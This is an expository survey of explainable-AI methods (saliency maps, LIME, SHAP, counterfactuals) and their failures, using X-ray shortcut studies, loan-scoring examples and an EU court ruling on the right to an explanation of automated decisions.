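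DeGrave and colleagues made the saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources of COVID-positive and COVID-negative images.

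The team then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more.

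The shoulders also tended to be higher in the positive images, and the heatmaps highlighted them there. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. They could not have learned from the heatmap alone that the position of the shoulders mattered, rather than something about the bones, so they had to guess this and test it.

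A map also does not explain why a marking predicts the disease. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes another COVID-19 model, whose Grad-CAM map highlighted a letter R. As with the asthma patients, the likely reasons came from people who knew how hospitals work. The researchers suggest that newer machines may print the letter more often, or that hospitals in badly hit regions used such machines. It may also be easier to place the letter on the detector when a patient is lying face down, as many COVID-19 patients do.

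Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A model could use either as a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

These models probably did little direct harm. Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

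### Maps that hardly depend on the network

In both cases the researchers checked the maps by editing images. Without such a check, a convincing map can be misleading. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map must depend on a network's weights to explain what the network learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until they had replaced all the learned weights, and compared the maps before and after.

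The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the maps from guided backpropagation did not change even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without any training. An object's outline often looks like a sensible explanation, so a person judging by eye could easily accept such a map.

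With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the credits changed so much that their ranking no longer matched the original. The outline persists because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which brings the image into the map. The same was true of a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and in some networks the basic form of LRP is equivalent to that method.

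In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The integrated gradients map also kept the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake it for a real explanation.

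Some of the researchers who developed LRP replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They agreed that a good map should depend on the weights, but objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change when weights are randomised. A map of random noise would get an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, a faithful map shouldn't highlight it before or after the change. They also found that randomising a layer left some networks' outputs similar, because these networks have connections that bypass it.

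Binder and colleagues prefer to cover parts of an image and check whether the score falls most when the highlighted parts are covered. In this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But as Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out in 2017, a score may fall simply because the network was never trained on images with holes or blurred patches.

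The reply is a convincing argument against using the 2018 test to rank methods. It is a weaker defense of a map that stays the same when every layer is random, because no learned lower layers remain that could explain the similarity. Such a map may still highlight parts of the image that matter, since objects have edges and networks often respond to objects, but it would be a poor guide to what a particular network had learned wrongly.

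### Looking for an unknown shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues knew from the start that their data made shortcuts likely, but someone checking a finished model often doesn't suspect any. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks with shortcuts they had planted. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

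The researchers then added the same signal to images that a network had placed in other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these images moved into the chosen class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. For comparison, they used normal networks in which the figure was below 10 per cent.

When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, but they often did so for normal networks too. The table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad is the plain gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image.

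| Map | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog networks, a highlighted tag is almost no evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation scores highest at finding the tag, but it also scores highest for normal networks, possibly because a tag has sharp edges. Someone who trusted these maps could remove a harmless tag and leave the real fault in place. The edits in the horse and COVID-19 studies avoid this mistake, because swapping a tag does not affect a network that ignores it.

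The blurred background was much harder to find. In the bone-age networks that relied on it, the maps' similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.21. Real X-rays have comparable shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 images. Because they affect the whole image, a heatmap has no particular spot to highlight.

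Adebayo and colleagues also considered a person who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. They compared the maps that normal and tag-reliant bone-age networks gave for such images. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, however, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. A person with a single network has no normal one to compare it with and would not know what the difference meant, but software might be able to use the difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to measure how well different types of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective.

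The 2022 study also tested a concept-based method called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method finds a direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. It then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two with fewer false alarms than the maps but missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for normal and tag-reliant networks were statistically indistinguishable. A related method finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only a quarter of cases.

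Finally, 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median ratings were:

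| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those given both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty classifier. Knowing what to look for helps, but people often lack that knowledge in real use.

The horse tag is a partial counterexample, because a heatmap revealed a shortcut that nobody had suspected. But the circumstances were favourable, since the tag was visible and usually in the same corner, the researchers were looking at photographs that contained it, and they had a second classifier whose heatmaps looked quite different.

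The neural network's own shortcut was harder to find. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing anything wrong. They then used a computer to shrink the heatmaps to a common size and group similar ones, so that a person could look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders of the images. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. When the researchers filled the space differently, the network's output changed considerably.

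Grouping heatmaps looks more promising for discovering shortcuts than asking people to inspect them one at a time. Someone still has to recognise what the heatmaps in a group have in common, and the method would probably work poorly for a shortcut such as blur, which leaves no clear pattern in the heatmaps.

### Newer maps and changes to training

Some newer classifiers pass the test that guided backpropagation failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier called HiT and repeats the 2018 procedure of randomising its weights layer by layer, which changes the saliency maps a great deal. This sensitivity is necessary, but plain gradient maps had it too, and they still highlighted tags that the dog networks ignored. A better test would be to plant shortcuts in such a model and see whether people unaware of them can find them.

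Other researchers try to prevent shortcuts during training. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* treats shortcuts as a major concern in medical imaging and describes two such approaches for chest X-rays. One adjusts statistically for confounders, which are factors, such as the hospital, that are related to both the image and the label. The other trains the model on records of where radiologists looked as well as on the labels.

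DeGrave and colleagues recommend first collecting and processing all the X-rays the same way as those the system will later receive. They also suggest training models to predict how severe the visible signs of disease are, since a label that only records whether the patient has COVID-19 may have little to do with what the X-ray shows. These changes address the source of the shortcuts, while cropping out the letters would have removed only one shortcut and left the shoulders, the image edges and the contrast for the next network to learn.

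## Explaining a refused loan with LIME and SHAP

The features in loan data have names, unlike the pixels in an X-ray. But if the lender's model is a black box, a list of its features does not show how it combines them. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which assigns each feature a contribution to a single output. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods for such data, do not need access to the model's internals.

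For *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common type, used by 70.6 per cent, but respondents named 16 different techniques. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4 per cent). Almost a quarter (23.5 per cent) had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

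The research literature gives such people little help in choosing. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77 per cent proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11 per cent included a study with users. The figures are approximate because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 per cent of a sample of 25.

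### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 35. An applicant with other debts and a missed payment scores 58 and asks how much the debts and the missed payment each contributed to that score.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant, so a short weighted sum could imitate it there. The software first creates variations on the applicant by removing facts at random, and runs the bank's model on each variation. It then gives each variation a weight, which is smaller the more the variation differs from the real applicant. With two facts there are only four variations:

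| Other debts | Missed payment | Model's risk score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 58 | 1 |
| no | yes | 30 | ½ |
| yes | no | 20 | ½ |
| no | no | 10 | ¼ |

The weights come from the formula

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the applicant x and the variation z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. In the table, D² is the number of facts removed and σ² is about 1.44, so each removal halves the weight.

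LIME then looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The first part adds up the squared differences between the bank's model f and the simple model g, giving more weight to errors close to the applicant. The second part, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features in an explanation. Trying every selection of features would take too long, so the software selects them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected features.

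If each variation in the table appears once, and the explanation may use both features, the best fit is

g = 2 + 22 · (other debts) + 32 · (missed payment)

LIME would therefore attribute 22 points to the debts and 32 to the missed payment. The fit is imperfect, since g gives the applicant 56 instead of 58 and is 8 points too low for a person with neither problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, and suggest telling users how well g fits.

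The result also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If it is very wide, all four variations count equally and the credits are 19 and 29. As it narrows, the credits approach 28 and 38, the drops in the score from removing only the debts or only the missed payment. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this width as an example of a parameter that users must choose although nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation it controls.

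### Dividing the score fairly

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a formula for dividing the winnings of a team among its players, and SHAP applies it to the features of a model. The credit for feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The factorials count orderings. The formula amounts to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

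For the refused applicant, the starting point is a person with neither problem, who scores 10. Revealing the debts first raises the score from 10 to 20, a change of 10. Revealing them second, after the missed payment, raises it from 30 to 58, a change of 28. The credit for the debts is the average of these changes, 19. The missed payment changes the score by 20 if revealed first and 38 if revealed second, so its credit is 29. The starting score and the two credits add up exactly to the applicant's score, 10 + 19 + 29 = 58.

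Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other features are. They show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME's weighted sum lacks local accuracy, since it gave 56 instead of 58.

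Exact calculation is rarely practical. A model with 20 features has more than a million sets S, and each extra feature doubles that number. Most models also cannot run with features missing, so the software must fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as an average over people who share the applicant's known features, but this is hard to compute, so they approximate it by assuming the features are independent. The software can then fill the gaps with values from any applicants in the data.

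To reduce the number of sets, their Kernel SHAP method samples some of them and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, with the weights

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of known features in the set and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when all the features are known or none are, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. With the four variations in the table, the fit is 10 + 19 · (other debts) + 29 · (missed payment), where 19 and 29 are the same Shapley values as before. In this example, LIME and SHAP run the model on the same four variations and differ only in how they weight them.

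If the applicant paid off the debts, leaving only the missed payment, the model's score would fall from 58 to 30 and the bank would approve the loan. The explanation attributes only 19 points to the debts, not 28, because it also averages in the effect they would have on a person who had never missed a payment. An applicant could easily subtract 19 from 58 and wrongly expect a score of 39, which would mean another refusal.

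### A decisive input with no credit

The benefits office's two-unit network approves payment only for exactly one claim. For the couple with two recorded claims, and with no claims as the baseline, both Shapley values are 0, even though removing either claim would change the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients also gives both claims zero credit. The first claim revealed raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. A Shapley value averages over both orders, so each claim's changes of +1 and −1 cancel.

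Yet removing either claim would get the couple paid, so a clerk would be badly mistaken to conclude from the zeros that the number of claims did not matter.

LIME does better here if its neighbourhood is narrow enough. With the weights from the loan example, each claim gets a credit of −⅓, which at least has the right sign. With equal weights, both credits are zero again.

### When ethnicity is a copy of another feature

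How SHAP fills in the values of omitted features matters most when features are related. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with a model that uses only its first input, f(x1, x2) = x1, and data in which x2 is a copy of x1. Both inputs are 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest, so the average output is ½. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and SHAP divides the difference from the average, ½, between the two inputs.

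The interventional version fills gaps without regard to the known features. Learning that x1 is 1 then raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and learning x2 never changes it. The conditional version fills gaps only from cases that match the known features. If we learn first that x2 is 1, we can infer that x1 is also 1, so the expected output rises by ½, to 1. If we learn x2 second, the expected output doesn't change, so the average change from learning x2 is ¼.

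| Version | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. They think an explanation should show how each input affects the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, and that the way to find this is to set that input and leave the others alone. On this view, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee adopted for convenience was better than the definition it was meant to approximate. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice should depend on the application. They tried both versions on credit risk and on biological discovery, and a different one did better in each.

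Now suppose that x1 records whether an applicant lives in a certain district, x2 records whether the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority, and an output of 1 is a refusal. The interventional version gives ethnicity zero credit. This is accurate in that changing the ethnicity field would not change any decision. But a bank could cite that zero as evidence that its model treats ethnic groups alike, even though the model refuses every minority applicant and nobody else.

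Conditional SHAP gives ethnicity half the credit, which draws attention to the pattern. However, it would give the same credits if the model ignored the district and used ethnicity directly, so an auditor could not tell from the credits whether deleting the ethnicity field would change the model's decisions.

It therefore helps to calculate both the conditional and interventional versions, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does when testing an audit tool on US census data. If ethnicity gets credit only in the conditional version, the model is probably using a proxy for it, whereas credit in both versions means the model is using ethnicity directly. Neither version can give ethnicity credit if it is not among the features.

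*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which counts indirect effects. Ethnicity gets 0.25 for its effect through the district if it influences where people live, and zero if the two merely occur together. This is closer to what people mean by a cause of discrimination, but somebody must first decide which features influence which, which cannot be learned from the model.

Another weakness of the interventional version is that the software must run the model on people who live in the district but do not belong to the minority, and the data contain no such people. With real loan data, the software might combine one person's age of 20 with another's 30 years in the same job. LIME creates similar combinations when it varies features independently. As with partly covered images, the model's outputs for such unfamiliar cases may be arbitrary, but they still affect how much credit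 each feature gets in a real applicant's explanation. The conditional version avoids this problem but credits features that the model does not use.

### Different answers for the same refusal

The choices of neighbourhood and version would matter even if the software could run the model on every possible variation. LIME normally uses a random sample of variations, so its explanation can also change between runs. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on the same prediction, made by a model of 500 decision trees trained on breast cancer data. Even the top three features came out in different orders.

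Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to this kind of noise, but *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random sampling as the main source of the instability. A larger sample helps, though the size needed is hard to know in advance. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two measures of how much repeated explanations vary and try them on credit risk data. A lender could use these measures to avoid giving an applicant a reason that a second run would contradict, but they don't show whether a stable reason is correct.

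Different methods can also contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a denied loan where bankruptcy was a reason for the denial in one explanation and a reason against it in another. This data scientist was willing to trust the prediction only with the first explanation.

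Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input. One of their datasets, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants, so a feature that ranked high with one method tended to rank low with the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because its 20 features give the rankings more ways to differ.

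Explanations that conflict in this way can both be correct. Suppose each missed payment adds 5 points to a risk score, the average applicant has missed three payments, and this applicant has missed two. The gradient is +5, because another missed payment would raise the score. The interventional SHAP value is 5 × (2 − 3) = −5, because the applicant has missed fewer payments than average. The bankruptcy explanations may have differed for a similar reason.

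The pattern of disagreement supports this reading, at least for the gradient-based methods. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure the effect of small changes, agreed closely with each other. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, which also account for the size of the feature, also agreed closely with each other. The methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other.

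When explanations disagree, people rarely choose between them by asking which question each method answers. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants explained their choices, 33 per cent of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 32 per cent were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults, because they may discard the explanation that reveals a surprising one, such as a model's reliance on a copyright tag or a patient's asthma. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36 per cent had no way of resolving them.

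*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients are both misleading when they give zero credit to both of the couple's claims.

### What credits cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) that this kind of failure is general. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

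The main theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way of interest inside that range and to follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the methods do recover a linear model's behaviour.

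Under these assumptions, suppose a person wants to know whether a higher value of the feature would raise or lower the score, and has only the credits to go on. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models in which the score rises, and specificity the lowest probability over all those in which it falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the credits and flips a coin scores ½ on both, so no way of reading the credits can guarantee better results than guessing. The same is true of deciding whether the feature affects the output at all.

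Suppose a model approves loans according to savings alone, an applicant has 10,000 in savings, and the baseline is no savings. In one model, the approval score rises steadily from 0 to 5 as savings go from 0 to 10,000. In another, it rises from 0 to 8 at 7,000, then falls by one point per thousand, reaching 5 at 10,000. Completeness requires that savings receive a credit of 5 in both cases. But saving more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. The proof generalises this by changing a model far from the applicant until it produces any desired credit, while keeping its behaviour near the applicant the same.

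The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the credits mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues studied this for very simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is a random number. They found that, at x = 1 and for a certain range of baselines, between 25 and 50 per cent of credits have the opposite sign to the direction in which the output moves.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained the outputs for 20 examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time and reran the network. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying which features mattered. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes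 did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

People do use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change. A defender of SHAP could fairly say that the mathematics was never meant for this, as the example with missed payments shows. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. The couple's two claims show how that inference can fail.

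The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but an applicant may learn very little from it. If a model consists of decision trees, its output moves in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, both for features the model uses and for those it ignores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses gradients of stepwise functions as an example of an explanation that provides no information about the model's behaviour.

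*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution fails even for functions with just one group of correlated features, which are much simpler than those Bilodeau and colleagues considered. It also argues that crediting whole groups can avoid this failure. In the example with district and ethnicity, the pair would get 0.5 in both versions of SHAP. This removes the arbitrary division of credit but hides which feature the model uses.

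Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. For example, one might ask whether changing any of ten features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the features do, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A bank could easily run a loan model 20,000 times, but an applicant usually can't run it at all.

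### The case for post-hoc explanations

Despite these problems, many people who use explanation methods find them helpful. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 per cent said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4 per cent said moderately. The researchers warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier work found enthusiasm even among people who misunderstood the explanations. In the same survey, 44.1 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account by one of the researchers, Srinivas (2026) adds that users cannot quantify the benefits.

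Better evidence comes from cases in which an explanation exposed a fault that somebody could then confirm. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 per cent of test messages correctly, but LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. When the researchers checked the training data, they found that "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the messages, and that 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Anyone could verify that count without trusting LIME, and it gave the researchers a reason to clean the data and retrain the classifier.

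*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) bases a general argument on a case of this kind. Researchers had trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. The explanations suggested that the best model relied on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell rather than the beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. They also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

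For Oh, this shows that an explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models, provided they state the limits of the simplification and test its implications. Oh also replies to critics who prefer interpretable models, including Cynthia Rudin, that such models simplify the world too, and that people who accept an imperfect match between an interpretable model and reality should also accept one between an explanation and a black box.

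That reply is reasonable for diabetes research, where the model is only a means of learning about the disease. It is much weaker for a refused loan, because the applicant is asking about the model itself. An interpretable model may predict repayment badly and still show correctly why it refused this person, whereas a post-hoc explanation may be wrong even about that. Oh limits the argument to scientific uses and acknowledges that it relies mainly on one case study.

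A lender may have more reason than a scientist to hide what its model does. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people can deliberately hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. They conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model is fair.

Oh's most useful point for lending is that people can question a model far more systematically than they can question a human expert. The diabetes researchers checked their explanations by measuring tissue, and a bank can check an explanation by changing the applicant's record and running the model again. Without the debts, the applicant's score is 30, which is low enough for approval. The model gives this score even though LIME and SHAP disagree about how much the debts added, with LIME giving them 22 points and SHAP 19.

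## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A bank can rerun its model to check an explanation, but an applicant usually has to rely on what the bank discloses. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. An Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, used this right after a mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025 in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what companies must explain.

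### An explanation that did not match the decision

The phone company had refused CK a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that it could keep the rest secret to protect its business.

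In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the firm had calculated the score. The firm disclosed nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then appointed an expert, who said the firm should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answers.

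The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to understand but did not account for the refusal.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that they cannot properly use their right to contest a decision without understanding why the company made it.

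The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, how it reached the result and which personal data it used. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the system is too complex. It also cannot just hand over a complicated formula or describe every step of the calculation, since most people would not understand either. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. If the actual assessment differed from the one CK had received, the company had to explain how it produced the actual one.

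If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority that has the formula can also check whether the company's plain-language account is true, which CK could not do.

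The Court suggested that a company could, for example, explain a decision by telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

### Counterfactual explanations

This suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received a loan with an income of £45,000. The lender can say this without revealing how its model works. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an alternative input x′ that solves

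minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model, y′ is the decision the applicant wanted, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. If the model produces a score, the computer can instead minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is now the score needed for approval. The number λ sets the penalty for missing that score, and the computer raises it until the result is close enough.

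Suppose a lender uses the following rule, with money in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 30:

score = income + 5 · (years in current job) − 2 · debts − 10 · (lives in the northern district)

An applicant from the northern district earns 30, has been in the same job for two years and owes 5. The score is 30 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 20, so the lender refuses. Any one of the changes below would raise the score to exactly 30. The distance is the size of the change divided by how much that feature typically varies between applicants.

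| Change | Size | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 instead of 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Four years in the job instead of two | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| No debts instead of 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| A home in another district | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Combinations work too, such as an income of 34 with debts of 2. All these counterfactuals are true, and which one counts as the smallest change depends on how the lender measures distance. In the table, the smallest change is two more years in the job. It would be the higher income if incomes typically varied by 40, and the move to another district if the lender compared the raw sizes of the changes. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and say that several diverse counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the closest one.

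A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. If the applicant finds a new job that pays 40, the years in the current job fall to zero, and the score is still 40 + 0 − 10 − 10 = 20. The counterfactual about income holds only if everything else stays the same. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that such explanations often ignore how one feature affects another.

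### Why a counterfactual does not show that a refusal was wrong

Applicants may want to know how to get a loan next time, or to challenge the refusal. Huang and Grote point out that these aims require different counterfactuals. People cannot change their ethnicity, so "you would have been accepted if you were white" is useless as advice, but it may be strong evidence of discrimination.

A company that wants to avoid a challenge can choose a harmless counterfactual from the many that are true. In the example, the lender could mention the two years in the job but not the district. Checking for discrimination may also take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who isn't white and would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept a white man. Two such features give three combinations of changes to check, and ten give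 1,023.

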